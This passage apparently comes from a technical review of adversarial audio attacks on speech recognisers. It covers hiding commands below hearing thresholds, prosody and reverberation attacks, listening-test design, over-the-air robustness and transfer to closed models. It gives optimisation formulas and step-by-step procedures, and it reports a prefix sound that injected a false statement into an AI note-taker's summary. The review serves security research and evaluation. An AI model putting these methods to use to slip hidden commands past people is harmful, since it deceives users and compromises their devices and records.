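In listening tests, the hidden words were unintelligible, but the perturbation was often audible when compared with the original. Twenty-two people, none of them native English speakers, transcribed recordings over headphones in a soundproofed room. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and none of them made out the hidden text. Another 30 people rated sound quality from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. They rated the attacks with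 thresholds above those without, but usually still rated the original higher. One altered recording of birdsong came closest to the original, with many ratings above 80.

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, an end-to-end recogniser from Google, again with full access. They found it hard to push a large perturbation below the masking threshold directly, so they worked in two stages. The first took 1,000 steps to find a small perturbation that produced the target, much as Carlini and Wagner did. The second took 4,000 steps to move it below the threshold, without limiting its largest sample. They raised α by a fifth every 20 steps if the attack still worked, and lowered it by a fifth every 50 steps if it had stopped working.

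Lingvo produced exactly the target sentence in all 1,000 attacks, whereas it transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without a mistake. The targets were about as long as the original sentences, because fitting a long sentence into a short clip is much harder.

They recruited 80 people online, discarded three who failed simple control questions, and gave each person one of three tasks.

| Task | Unaltered recording | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
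|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a single clip contains any noise | 19% heard noise | 23% heard noise | 66% heard noise |
| Pick the more natural of two clips, one of them the original | 50% expected by chance | 66% picked the original | 82% picked the original |
| Say whether two clips are identical, one of them the original | 85% said yes | 76% said yes | 24% said yes |

The first task is closest to a real attack, in which the victim never hears the original. In that task, the masked attack was statistically indistinguishable from clean speech. In the other two tasks, people could compare the clips and did better than chance, which shows that the perturbation could be heard. Hiding the perturbation was much harder when the attack also had to withstand echoes. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the masked recordings that Qin and colleagues had optimised for simulated rooms.

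### Changes that people hear but accept

A person who hears a change may still not suspect an attack. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes aiming for a recording that seems normal to people and to any automatic checks along the way, rather than for an inaudible perturbation. This goal suits attacks on voice assistants in particular, because nobody in the room has an original to compare the recording with.

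Speech offers a natural source of variation. People say the same sentence with different pitch, speed, rhythm and loudness, which together make up its prosody. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *SMACK*, change the prosody and leave the words and the voice as they were. They feed the text of the sentence and the original recording into a model that generates speech. A list of numbers p controls the prosody from moment to moment, and the attacker optimises this list instead of the audio samples:

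minimise over p: L(f(G(text, x, p)), t) + w · Q(G(text, x, p))

Here G is the speech generator, L measures the distance from the target transcript in spelling and pronunciation, and Q penalises poor sound quality. A search modelled on natural selection, which can add and remove numbers, finds a promising p. Small trial changes then refine it.

Yu and colleagues tested this on five recognisers, including three commercial services, with 500 recordings and five target phrases for each. On average, 84.9% of the attacks produced the exact target. Some targets differed from the original much more than others, and the attack worked better when the two sounded alike. Longer commands reduced the predicted sound quality. The attack is therefore less flexible than one that can turn any sentence into any other, but it adds no noise for a listener to notice.

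In one study, 168 listeners misheard 2.15% of the words in the original recordings, 4.68% in the prosody attacks and 18.8% in Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.77, 3.58 and 1.89 respectively. This is good evidence that the prosody attacks sounded clear and fairly natural, though each group contained only four clips. It doesn't show that people would find the speech appropriate, since a calm request spoken with an angry rhythm could sound natural and still seem odd to anyone who knows the speaker.

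Echo is another change that people hear all the time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvReverb*, argue that an added perturbation always involves a difficult trade-off between audibility and strength, because the attacker lays a second sound over the first. They use reverberation instead. A room combines each sound with delayed and weakened copies of itself, a process that mathematicians call convolution:

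x′(n) = Σ_m r(m) · x(n − m)

Each value r(m) is the strength of the copy delayed by m samples. Normally the shape of the room determines these values, but here the attacker chooses them to change the recogniser's output. Since the perturbation consists of copies of the speech, it fades when the speaker stops and leaves no separate hiss in the pauses. An echo can still reveal the attack if it doesn't suit the setting, for example if a voice in a small kitchen sounds as if it came from a church.

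Attackers who can choose the original recording can also use music or birdsong instead of speech, as Schönherr and colleagues recommended. An attack on speech has to suppress the original words as well as add new ones, and by their measure the perturbations in music exceeded the hearing threshold by much less than those in speech. *Hearing Without Noticing*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that making perturbations smaller has not kept attacks on closed systems well hidden in the physical world. It develops the idea of using music by adding a method for selecting suitable music and a loss term that accounts for listeners' attention. The experiments cover five commercial recognition services and three voice assistants.

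### Quieter attacks on Whisper

Some recent work on Whisper has gone back to making the perturbation smaller. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) starts from a 2024 attack by Raina and colleagues that makes Whisper return an empty transcript. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker. The attacker places a short sound before the speech, optimised to make Whisper produce this marker first. The same sound works on most recordings, so the attacker needs to compute it only once.

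The original attack used a 0.64-second sound with a peak amplitude of 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the largest value an audio file can store. Wong and Shen lowered the limit to 0.005, a reduction of 12 decibels, and tested the attack on two of the smallest English versions of Whisper. It still prevented any transcript on 94.8% of recordings for the larger model and 80.4% for the smaller. They could also shorten the sound to about 0.4 seconds. When they aimed only to cut the transcript short, the limits seemed to fall further, but they ran most experiments only once, and training for the larger model didn't converge.

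They describe the result as less perceptible, but they judged this from amplitude and length, without a listening test. That is a weak basis because the sound comes before the speech, where there is little to mask it, and a louder sound only weakly masks one that precedes it. A limit of 0.005 corresponds to about 164 on the 16-bit scale. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1,000, that is more than three times the limit that Nafez and colleagues set for perturbations spread across the speech. Twelve decibels is a real improvement, but a brief noise in a quiet room may still be easy to hear.

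### What the automatic measures miss

The results of Schönherr and colleagues show how SNR can mislead. Among their successful attacks, those with λ at 20 decibels had a better average SNR (21.76 decibels) than those with λ at zero (19.38 decibels). But the attacks with λ at zero did better on their measure based on hearing thresholds, and listeners slightly favored them too.

Eisenhofer and colleagues use segmental SNR, which averages the decibel ratios of 16-millisecond segments, so quiet segments count as much as loud ones. For example, a recording might be half speech and half pause, with a constant perturbation throughout. If the speech has 1,000 times the power of the perturbation, and the background sound in the pause has the same power as the perturbation, the ordinary SNR is 27 decibels. The segmental SNR is 15 decibels, the average of 30 and 0. The lower figure reflects the hiss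 that a listener would notice in the pause. But segmental SNR still ignores frequency and masking, and Eisenhofer and colleagues found that music scored better than speech even when the attacks sounded similarly distorted.

These ratios don't make sense for a prosody attack. If a speaker stretches one word by a tenth of a second, every later sample is different, and subtracting one recording from the other leaves a signal about as loud as the speech. Reverberation causes a similar problem. For such changes, researchers need a measure of how the result sounds.

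PESQ, a 2001 measure for telephone networks, predicts a quality score by comparing a processed recording with the original. Abdullah and colleagues doubted that telephone measures suit these attacks, but *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) provides some evidence in PESQ's favour. Fourteen people rated 80 clips, including originals, noisy copies and several types of optimised distortion, and PESQ correlated with their ratings at 0.90 for individual clips. This supports using PESQ for distortions like these, but not for an attack designed to exploit PESQ itself.

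Newer measures use neural networks that learn from people's ratings and don't need the original. UTMOS, one of the most popular, learned from ratings of synthetic speech by 187 systems, and its ranking of such systems agrees closely with that of listeners. Huang and Toda tested whether it could also withstand an attack. They took 30 clean recordings and pushed each one as far as possible from the original while keeping the predicted score constant:

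minimise over x: −‖x − x₀‖ + λ · |g(x) − g(x₀)|

Here x₀ is the original, g is the UTMOS score, and λ sets the penalty for changing that score. One method optimised the waveform directly, and two others worked through systems that generate audio from a more compact description. All three produced badly degraded speech with a high UTMOS score. In the direct method, the first step buried the speech in white noise, and both UTMOS and PESQ scored it very low. Further steps adjusted the noise slightly until the UTMOS score was high again, while the PESQ score stayed low.

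The reverse attack, which aimed to lower the score without harming the sound, was much less successful. In the best case, it lowered the UTMOS score to 1.36 out of 5, but it also lowered listeners' ratings from 4.46 to 3.11. Huang and Toda left the first attack out of their listening test because they had already found severe damage using PESQ and by listening themselves.

Their result matters for attacks on recognisers because some attackers optimise towards a learned quality score. In *SMACK*, the penalty Q comes from the predictor NISQA, and Yu and colleagues then report NISQA scores as evidence of good quality. The search may have raised those scores partly by exploiting weaknesses in NISQA. Huang and Toda attacked only UTMOS, so NISQA might be more robust, though they avoided using NISQA as a reference because it might be vulnerable too. The ratings from 168 people are therefore much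 better evidence of quality in *SMACK* than its NISQA scores. A researcher who uses a predictor in the loss should at least report scores from a different one and check a sample with listeners.

### What a sound listening test needs

An attack can be called hidden if people don't notice a change, or if they notice something but can't make out the command, so a listening test should ask about each separately. Yakura and Sakuma (2018) did this in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. For each of six recordings, 25 people said whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and then which of eight phrases they thought it contained. For five of the recordings, only one or two people picked the right phrase, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing.

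That is strong evidence that the commands were unintelligible. Yakura and Sakuma went further and called the attacks almost unnoticeable. But they also wrote that the attacks sounded like mere noise, and someone who hears an unexplained noise has noticed something. Qin and colleagues report that in one of these attacks the perturbation was larger than the original sound. The transcription tests by Schönherr and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues address a third question, whether people still understand the original words.

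Listeners should not know which recordings are altered, and the test needs to include unaltered ones for comparison. Qin and colleagues found that 23% of people heard noise in their attacks, but 19% heard noise in clean speech, so the 23% is not a detection rate. The mix of clips also changes the answers. When Qin and colleagues repeated the task with obviously noisy attacks, only 6% heard noise in the clean recordings, probably because the contrast made them sound cleaner. Researchers can therefore compare two attacks reliably only within the same test.

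The quality test that Schönherr and colleagues used, MUSHRA, has these controls built in. Listeners rate several versions of a clip against a labelled original. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately bad version called the anchor. Someone who rates the unlabelled copy poorly or the anchor well isn't listening carefully or has unsuitable equipment. Eisenhofer and colleagues made their anchor from the combined noise of the attacks under test, so that it sounded similar to them but worse and listeners couldn't recognise it by the kind of noise alone.

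They also calculated in advance that they needed 324 participants, and recruited 355. Participants could use headphones or loudspeakers but not phones. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings, but the main result held for both groups and regardless of age, gender and first language. A test like this is more informative about everyday listening than one in a soundproofed room. The soundproofed room is a harder test for an attacker, however, because background noise in a home would help cover the perturbation. Ideally a study would include both settings and state the playback volume, since an attack hidden at a low volume may become audible when someone turns the sound up.

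A test with few listeners may not show whether people can hear an attack. Suppose 200 people judge a clean clip and another 200 judge an attack, and the shares who hear noise are again 19% and 23%. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12 percentage points. The attack might add no audible noise, or it might cause about one more listener in eight to hear noise. To claim that people can't distinguish the attack from the original, researchers should decide before the test how large a difference would matter and recruit enough people to rule it out.

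Average results can also hide how well the most sensitive listeners detect an attack. An attack on a device in a living room fails if one person there notices it and intervenes, and that is likely to be the person with the best hearing. The range of audible frequencies shrinks with age, so a test on older adults could miss a high-pitched perturbation that a teenager would hear. Reporting results for each listener, or at least for the most sensitive tenth, would show these differences. Practice also matters, as participants in the study by Qin and colleagues were about 3% better at spotting attacks in the second half of the session than in the first.

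The listening test should match the claim made for the attack. If the attack is supposed to be inaudible, listeners should hear it alongside the original and do no better than chance at telling the two apart. If it is only supposed to be inconspicuous, they should hear it alone, without knowing the study's purpose, and perhaps while doing something else. Attacks that rely on music or echo need the second test, because a quality rating doesn't measure whether a distracted listener would find the audio suspicious.

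## Does an attack survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone?

Qin and colleagues gave Google's Lingvo recogniser digital files with masked perturbations, and it transcribed every one as the attacker's sentence. When they simulated playing such files in a room, the attack never worked, and neither did Carlini and Wagner's. A digital file is enough to attack a video platform or a transcription service, but an attack on a voice assistant has to reach it through its microphone.

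### What happens on the way to the recogniser

Small loudspeakers reproduce deep bass badly, and many microphones filter out sounds beyond the range of hearing, so anything the attacker adds at those frequencies is lost. Yakura and Sakuma (2018) kept their perturbations between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where they had observed less distortion. Loudness is also limited, and in *Imperio* (2019), Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues had to discard some attacks because the perturbation pushed samples past the largest value an audio file can hold.

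The room then adds echoes. Suppose the loudspeaker is 3 metres from the microphone, and a wall reflects a second copy of the sound along a path of 6 metres. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so the extra 3 metres delay the echo by 8.7 milliseconds, or 140 samples at 16,000 samples per second. Amplitude falls in proportion to distance, so the echo is half as strong as the direct sound if the wall absorbs nothing. If z is the signal the attacker plays, the microphone receives

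y(n) = z(n) + 0.5 · z(n − 140)

At 1,029 Hz the delay is nine cycles, so the echo reinforces the direct sound and the tone becomes 3.5 decibels louder. At 1,086 Hz the delay is nine and a half cycles, so the echo cancels half of the direct sound and the tone becomes 6 decibels quieter. The pattern repeats every 114 Hz.

Speech recognition still works fairly well with an echo. Lingvo's word error rate on unaltered recordings was about 4% for digital files and 15% in the simulated rooms. Adversarial perturbations are more fragile, because the attacker sets each sample using the gradient at that point in the recording. The echo repeats the perturbation 140 samples later, where the gradients are different, so its contributions mostly cancel out. The echo also changes the speech, so even the direct copy of the perturbation is added to a signal for which the attacker never computed gradients.

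A real room produces thousands of echoes, which together make up its impulse response h. The recording is a convolution, as in *AdvReverb*, with background noise w added:

y(n) = Σ_m h(m) · z(n − m) + w(n)

In the example, h is 1 at m = 0, 0.5 at m = 140 and zero everywhere else. The reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. It was at least 0.42 seconds in the laboratory where Schönherr and colleagues ran most of their tests. Sound travels 144 metres in 0.42 seconds.

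Background noise can be much louder than the perturbation. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) measured noise of 42 decibels in a quiet office, 60 in a small apartment with a loud air conditioner and 66 in a car at 40 to 50 miles per hour. Conversational speech is about 60 decibels at one metre. A perturbation 27 decibels quieter than the speech, the limit Nafez and colleagues set for digital files, would arrive at about 33 decibels, 9 decibels below even the office noise.

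The recording also starts at a moment the attacker can't choose. The windows of wav2vec 2.0 are 320 samples apart, so they can line up with the perturbation in 320 ways. An attack optimised for one alignment may fail with the others. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, deals with this by adding silences of random length before and after the audio during optimisation.

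Ultrasound and laser injection are a different kind of attack. They exploit the microphone, which turns suitably modulated ultrasound or light into the same electrical signal as a spoken command.

### Optimising for many rooms

An attacker who doesn't know the room can look for a perturbation that works on average across many rooms. This method is expectation over transformation. Anish Athalye and colleagues developed it for images and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For audio, rooms and noise replace the viewing angles:

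minimise over δ: E[ℓ(f(h ∗ (x + δ) + w), t)] + c · ‖δ‖

The star stands for the convolution in the previous formula, and E for the average over room responses h and noises w. Nobody can average over every possible room, so the attacker works with random samples:

1. Draw a room response h and a noise w.
2. Convolve x + δ with h, add w, and run the recogniser on the result.
3. Compute the loss against the target t, and work backwards through the network and the room to get the gradient for every sample of δ.
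4. Update δ, then repeat with another room.

The gradient is simple to compute through the room's convolution, which only adds up scaled, delayed copies of the signal. If g_n is the gradient for sample n of the received signal, the gradient for sample m of the perturbation is Σ_n h(n − m) · g_n. With the single echo from the example, that is g_m + 0.5 · g_(m+140). It has two terms because a change to sample m reaches the recogniser twice, once directly and once as the echo.

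The room responses can be measured or simulated. The usual simulation treats each wall as a mirror, so that an echo seems to come straight from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind the wall. The echo's delay depends on the distance to that image, and its strength depends on both that distance and how much sound the wall absorbs. Yakura and Sakuma used 615 measured responses. Schönherr and colleagues simulated a new box-shaped room every ten steps, up to 15 metres long, with random dimensions, reverberation time, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. Protopopov used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step, and 10,000 steps took just over two days on one graphics card.

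### The first tests, 2018 and 2019

Yakura and Sakuma hid short phrases such as "open the door" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. They played the clips through a small portable loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room. For each of six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a version that made DeepSpeech output the exact phrase in all ten playbacks. The same versions also worked every time when broadcast over FM radio to a portable receiver in the room.

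The 100% success rate is partly a result of selection. Testing one combination meant playing 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. Yakura and Sakuma then reported the quietest version that never failed. An attacker who can't rehearse in the victim's room would have to choose a version without these test results. The phrases were also only two or three words long.

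They also showed how much the room responses help. With only the frequency limit and simulated noise, they needed a perturbation more powerful than the music to make DeepSpeech output "hello world", with an SNR of about −4 decibels. Adding room responses raised the SNR to 9.3 decibels for the Bach clip and 11.8 for the pop song, so the perturbation needed 22 to 36 times less power. Without the frequency limit or the noise, no attack worked.

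Qin and colleagues targeted full sentences, but only in simulated rooms. They optimised their attacks using 1,000 rooms and tested them in 100 others. Lingvo output the exact target 63% of the time, whereas it transcribed only 31% of unaltered recordings perfectly in the same rooms. However, the test rooms came from the same distribution as the training rooms, and the tests used no real loudspeaker or microphone. Qin and colleagues acknowledged that the attacks did not yet fully work over the air.

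Schönherr and colleagues tested their attacks on Kaldi in real rooms not used for optimisation. In the main tests, the loudspeaker was about 3 metres from the microphone. They made 20 attacks for each condition, played each one five times, and counted those that could produce exactly the target text. Five of the 20 succeeded with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, and none did with 0.65 seconds. Those attacks used simulated room responses of 512 samples, which cover 32 milliseconds of echoes at 16,000 samples per second. With responses of 8,192 samples, or about half a second, two of 20 succeeded at a reverberation time of 0.65 seconds.

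The results were similar in other rooms. Two attacks worked in a lecture room, one in a meeting room and one in an office. Schönherr and colleagues then blocked the direct path by putting the loudspeaker under a table or, for the office, outside the open door. Only one attack, played from outside the office, still worked.

They also tried tailoring the attack to the laboratory, using similar simulated rooms and a response measured on site. The generic attack had a lower word error rate relative to the target, and they concluded that it was clearly better. But each version produced six fully successful attacks out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong, so it is safer to conclude that knowing the room gave little advantage. That is still bad news for defenders, because an attacker doesn't need access to the room beforehand.

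Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one recording that works. This is true when nobody is near the device, but if people are present, every failed attempt gives them another chance to notice the attack.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Protopopov tested which parts of the simulation matter in an attack on wav2vec 2.0. He generated one recording for each setting and played it ten times through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. With the full simulation, four of the ten playbacks produced the exact target, and the average word error rate was 9%. Without simulated rooms, none did, and the word error rate was 87%. Leaving out the random silences reduced the successes to one in ten, and leaving out the frequency response of the loudspeaker and microphone reduced them to two. With so few playbacks, only the effect of the room simulation is clear.

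Attacks on speech translation have had more success, partly because they can use music, so there is no original speech to suppress. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) optimised the inputs of a music generator until two translation models, Seamless and Canary, translated the music as an insult such as "Shame on you". During optimisation they added room responses, noise and other people's speech. They then played the music half a metre from a microphone and a phone in a small room.

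Attacks succeeded in 25 to 47 of 60 trials (42% to 78%), depending on the language and model. An attack counted as successful if the translation was close enough in meaning to the target, which is an easier test than an exact match. The 60 trials were repeated playbacks of only six pieces of music, so the results are better evidence of how reliably those pieces work than of how often a new one would.

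Liu, Innuganti and Yan solved the timing problem that remains when someone is speaking live, which is that an ordinary perturbation has to line up with speech the attacker hasn't heard yet. Their attack, like the one Raina and colleagues used to silence Whisper, plays a short sound before the speech and works whatever the person says next. The sound lasts about a second, and during optimisation they varied the silence around it by up to two seconds. In one version the recogniser adds a chosen phrase to the start of the transcript, and in another the phrase replaces the whole transcript. They had full access to the models, which came from the Whisper and Omnilingual ASR families.

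On average, attacks that added a phrase succeeded 91.5% of the time, and those that replaced the transcript succeeded 89.5% of the time. In a parked car, with the loudspeaker near the driver's seat and the laptop on the passenger seat, the success rate was at least 93%. When the car was moving at 40 to 50 miles per hour, the rate fell to between 73% and 83%. The optimisation used no recordings of car noise, so an attacker who included them might do better.

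Liu, Innuganti and Yan also tested the sounds on five people holding spontaneous conversations, and report consistently high success. In another demonstration, the sound added "Next week's meeting is cancelled" to a transcript, and an AI note-taking tool repeated the false statement in its summary of the meeting. In a similar test on a voice assistant, the added phrase did not appear in Zoom's transcript of the same scene. They take this as confirmation that the attack is hidden from people, but a machine's transcript doesn't show what people hear. The result is better evidence that the attack didn't work on Zoom's recogniser.

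Untargeted attacks can also survive playback. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alters the output of a speech encoder, a network that represents sound in a more compact form, and converts the result back to audio. When 100 altered utterances were played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered recordings played the same way. The conversion to features and back probably caused few of these errors, because the word error rate was only 6.6% in a digital test without the adversarial loss.

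Attacks on speaker verification, the basis of voice authentication, only have to push the similarity score between two recordings above a threshold. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks with three loudspeakers and three phones in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*. They trained a neural network on pairs of original and re-recorded speech to predict how a given loudspeaker and phone would alter a recording. Unlike a convolution, the network can imitate distortion that depends on loudness. Using it raised the attacks' success rate by 17.8 percentage points on average, to at least 33.5%.

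As Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm, it uses the simulator to get a starting point and to determine when to stop, but doesn't pass gradients through it. Including the simulator in the gradient calculation might make the attack stronger. Even so, Kamel and colleagues expect deepfakes to survive playback better than perturbations, because deepfakes imitate the character of a voice and don't depend on an exact waveform. A deepfake is therefore probably more practical for impersonating a bank customer.

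| Experiment | System and goal | Loudspeaker to microphone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma, 2018 | DeepSpeech, targeted | 0.5 m | 100% for selected recordings |
| Schönherr and colleagues, 2019 | Kaldi, targeted | About 3 m in the main tests | 0 to 5 of 20 recordings |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Speech translation, targeted | 0.5 m | 42–78% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Speaker verification, targeted | 0.3 m | At least 33.5% |
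| Protopopov, 2026 | wav2vec 2.0, targeted | Not stated | Up to 4 of 10 playbacks |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Speech recognition, untargeted | Not stated | WER of 78% |
| Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026 | Whisper and Omnilingual ASR, targeted | 0.1–0.2 m indoors | 73–100%, including in a car |

Most of the high success rates were measured at short distances, where the room has little effect. Direct sound becomes 6 decibels quieter each time the distance doubles, while the combined level of the echoes stays about the same throughout a room. By a standard estimate, the two are equal at 0.057 · √(V/T) metres, where V is the room's volume in cubic metres and T is the reverberation time in seconds. For the laboratory in *Imperio* (157 cubic metres, 0.42 seconds), this distance is 1.1 metres. At 3 metres there, the echoes are about 9 decibels stronger than the direct sound. At 10 centimetres,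 the distance in some of the tests by Liu, Innuganti and Yan, the direct sound in that room would be about 21 decibels stronger than the echoes. Wang and colleagues used a soundproof studio, so their results mainly show the effect of the devices.

Some evidence suggests that attacks can work from further away. When Schönherr and colleagues moved the loudspeaker from 1 to 6 metres, the error rate did not keep rising steadily, which is what one would expect once echoes dominate. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) mentions an earlier attack that worked at up to 6 metres without a line of sight. The trigger sound in *GhostWord* (2026) works from 1.5 metres, but only on a model that the attacker has already tampered with. None of this shows that the 90% success rates at close range would hold across a living room.

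### Why robust attacks are easier to hear

A perturbation that has to work in many rooms is usually less effective than one made for a single room. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss and can change each sample by at most ε. If the gradient at one sample is 3 in one room and −1 in another, separate perturbations raise the loss by 3ε and ε, an average of 2ε. A shared perturbation has to make the same change in both rooms, so the best choice raises the loss by 3ε in the first and lowers it by ε in the second, an average gain of ε. More generally, if G_h is the gradient in room h, then for small changes the average gain is at most ε · |E[G_h]| for a shared perturbation and ε · E[|G_h|] for separate ones. The first bound never exceeds the second, so the attacker usually has to make a shared perturbation louder to compensate.

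Qin and colleagues found that listeners heard noise in all of the recordings optimised for simulated rooms. Adding the masking penalty to hide the attacks reduced this figure only to 83%, and it also reduced the success rate in the training rooms from 63% to 50%. In *Imperio*, hearing thresholds similarly cut the number of successful attacks from five to none when the reverberation time was 0.42 seconds and the shorter room response was used.

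Protopopov reports the opposite, that masking made his attack more robust. Four of ten playbacks succeeded with the masking penalty, and none of ten succeeded without it. But the masked attack was optimised for 11.5 hours, compared with one hour for the other, because his algorithm continued until the attack worked in every simulated room with the stronger penalty. The extra optimisation could explain the improvement, so a fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of steps. The masked attack still sounded like noise in the recording.

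Some attackers avoid the trade-off by making a sound that people will accept. Liu, Innuganti and Yan start from a phone notification or a car horn and penalise changes to it. On a scale from 1 to 5, listeners rated the results 2.4 to 2.9 for naturalness and 2.8 to 3.4 for unusualness, compared with 4.1 and 1.7 for real environmental sounds. These ratings don't show that the sounds pass for real ones, though someone might still ignore a strange beep in a busy office.

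Liao and colleagues come closest to an attack that is both robust and hard to notice. Ten volunteers compared altered and original clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. They transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%. This suggests the trade-off between robustness and concealment is less severe for untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong transcript, so many more perturbations work. However, Liao and colleagues call their physical test preliminary. It was small and did not vary the room, the distance or the background noise.

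### Movement, streets and telephone lines

Liu, Innuganti and Yan ran experiments in a moving car and with live speech, which partly answers Chen and colleagues' 2021 request for tests outside quiet rooms. The live tests used only one model, Whisper-base. Even in the moving car, the loudspeaker and the laptop stayed in the same place relative to each other.

At a walking pace, a person carrying a phone past a loudspeaker can change the length of the direct path by 1.4 metres in a second, which shifts the sound's arrival time by about 65 samples. The echoes change too, each at its own rate. A single room response can't describe this, so the attacker would have to simulate a response that changes during the recording. Movement also shifts the pitch by about 0.4%, or 4 Hz for a 1,000 Hz tone. None of the experiments in the table included this kind of movement. It would probably disrupt a one-second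 sound less than a perturbation spread over a long sentence.

Streets have fewer walls and so often weaker echoes, but traffic and wind add noise that changes from moment to moment. The results from a car at 40 to 50 miles per hour suggest that loud noise makes attacks less successful but doesn't stop them from working, though the engine, wind and road noise in that test was steady. Liu, Innuganti and Yan found that short bursts such as clicks and claps disrupted their attack much more than steady noise did, so attacks could be harder on a noisy street than in a car.

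Telephone lines are also difficult for attacks because they discard part of the signal. A traditional call carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, and mobile networks compress speech with codecs that keep only the information needed to reconstruct it. The FM broadcast by Yakura and Sakuma is an easier test because it largely preserves the waveform.

Liu, Wu and colleagues give some indication of how compression might affect a targeted attack. They applied several kinds of processing to digital files of their attacks on speech translation. Perturbations added to speech succeeded in 52 of 60 cases before processing, 27 after MP3 compression and 21 after resampling to 12,000 samples per second. Their adversarial music survived MP3 compression in eight of ten cases but resampling in only four. They had not optimised the attacks for either kind of processing, and a telephone codec removes more of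 the signal than MP3 compression does. An attacker could include a codec in the optimisation, as with room acoustics, but would need a differentiable approximation of it to compute gradients.

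## Can an attack work on a model the attacker cannot inspect?

Most of the researchers whose attacks still worked when played through a loudspeaker had full access to the recogniser. An attacker without that access can either send recordings to the system and learn from its answers, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate (a similar model the attacker can inspect) and hope that it transfers to the target.

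### Learning from queries

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can estimate it by changing one sample slightly and seeing how the loss responds:

g_i ≈ [ℓ(f(x + h · e_i), t) − ℓ(f(x), t)] / h

Here h is a small number, and e_i is a signal that is 1 at sample i and zero elsewhere. For ten seconds of speech, a single gradient takes 160,001 queries, one for each sample and one for the unaltered recording. An attacker with access to the model can get the same result with one backward pass through the network.

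Testing random directions is cheaper. The attacker adds a faint noise u to the recording, then subtracts the same noise from it, and compares the two losses. Averaged over n noises, the estimate is

g ≈ (1/n) · Σ_j u_j · [ℓ(f(x + h · u_j), t) − ℓ(f(x − h · u_j), t)] / 2h

An estimate from 100 noises takes 200 queries and is nearly at right angles to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle is about √(100/160,000), or 0.025, so a step of a given length makes only 2.5% as much progress as a step along the true gradient. The attacker needs about 40 such steps, or 8,000 queries, to match one white-box step. If the service takes half a second to answer each query, that takes more than an hour.

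This calculation also assumes that the service returns a score. Many services return only a transcript. A tiny change to the audio usually leaves the transcript the same, so the estimated gradient is zero. Attackers can then make larger changes and search for the ones that help the attack, as Yu and colleagues did when they varied the prosody of a sentence instead of its individual audio samples.

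An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate, a local model that imitates the target. Chen and colleagues describe Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack that trained a surrogate on a commercial speech recognition service's answers. Examples made on the surrogate alone rarely worked on the service, so the attackers combined it with a large open-source recogniser. Examples made with both fooled devices such as Google Home and Amazon Echo, but the attack still needed many queries, according to *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025).

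Sometimes the attacker cannot query the model. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) consider a speaker who wants to stop an eavesdropper's software from transcribing a call. The speaker doesn't know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses, never sees its output, and has no time to optimise a perturbation during a conversation, so the attack can only work by transferring from other models.

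### Two experiments with opposite results

Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained copies of DeepSpeech on the same audiobook recordings with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values. They then chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make one copy output one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial examples, some with faint added noise and some with loud. None made another copy output the target phrase or even include it among its ten most likely transcripts.

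Using the same seed made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics cards, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so two copies diverge during training. They also tried projected gradient descent, which can make the surrogate more confident in the target. None of the resulting 239,968 examples transferred either.

They had some success only with much easier targets. For each recording, they took the transcript that the surrogate ranked second most likely, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The faint examples transferred 6.5% of the time and the loud ones 40%. These rates fell to 3% and 31% with the third most likely transcript.

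Many of the examples were versions of the same attack, with at most 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase, so the main result is less precise than the number of examples makes it look. It is still strong evidence that an arbitrary phrase hardly ever transfers between models of this kind. But Abdullah and colleagues counted only exact matches with the target, so the experiment doesn't show how often the examples made the other copies produce a different wrong transcription.

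Chen and colleagues started from the same attack and also used DeepSpeech as the surrogate. They suspected that the failed examples fitted one model too closely, so they added random noise during optimisation and limited the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They hid each of ten commands in a two-second song clip and saved up to 150 versions of each. Five commands transferred to Microsoft's speech recognition service. For "turn off the light", 87 of the 92 versions that worked on the surrogate also worked on the service, but none worked on two later releases of DeepSpeech. For "where is my car", 120 of 141 versions worked on Microsoft's service and 140 worked on the later releases.

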